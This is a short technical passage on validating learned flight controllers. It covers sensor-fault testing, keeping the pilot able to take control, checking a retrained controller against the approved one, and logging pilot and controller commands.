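Engineers can test for sensor faults by feeding the controller readings that are frozen, delayed or wrong by a constant amount, especially near a limit or just after a handover. If the controller and its safety limits use the same sensor, one fault can corrupt both. The pilot may then have the only correct information, from looking out of the window, so the test should check that she can still take control.

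Suppose a controller is retrained after approval and gives nearly the same command as the approved version in 99.9% of recorded situations. At ten commands a second, the two would still differ noticeably about once every 100 seconds if the differences were spread evenly. Several different commands in a row during a landing could matter, even if a single one may not.

Replaying old flights through the new controller is a useful check, but it can't replace having pilots fly with the new one. The recorded pilots were reacting to the old controller and would have moved the stick differently with the new one. Pilots used to the old controller may also expect help that the new one no longer gives.

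Keeping the network fixed avoids some of these problems, but a new camera or a worn motor can still change how well it works. Operators should therefore record the pilot's and controller's commands as well as the applied command. The applied command alone could look normal even if the pilot was working harder each month to correct the controller.
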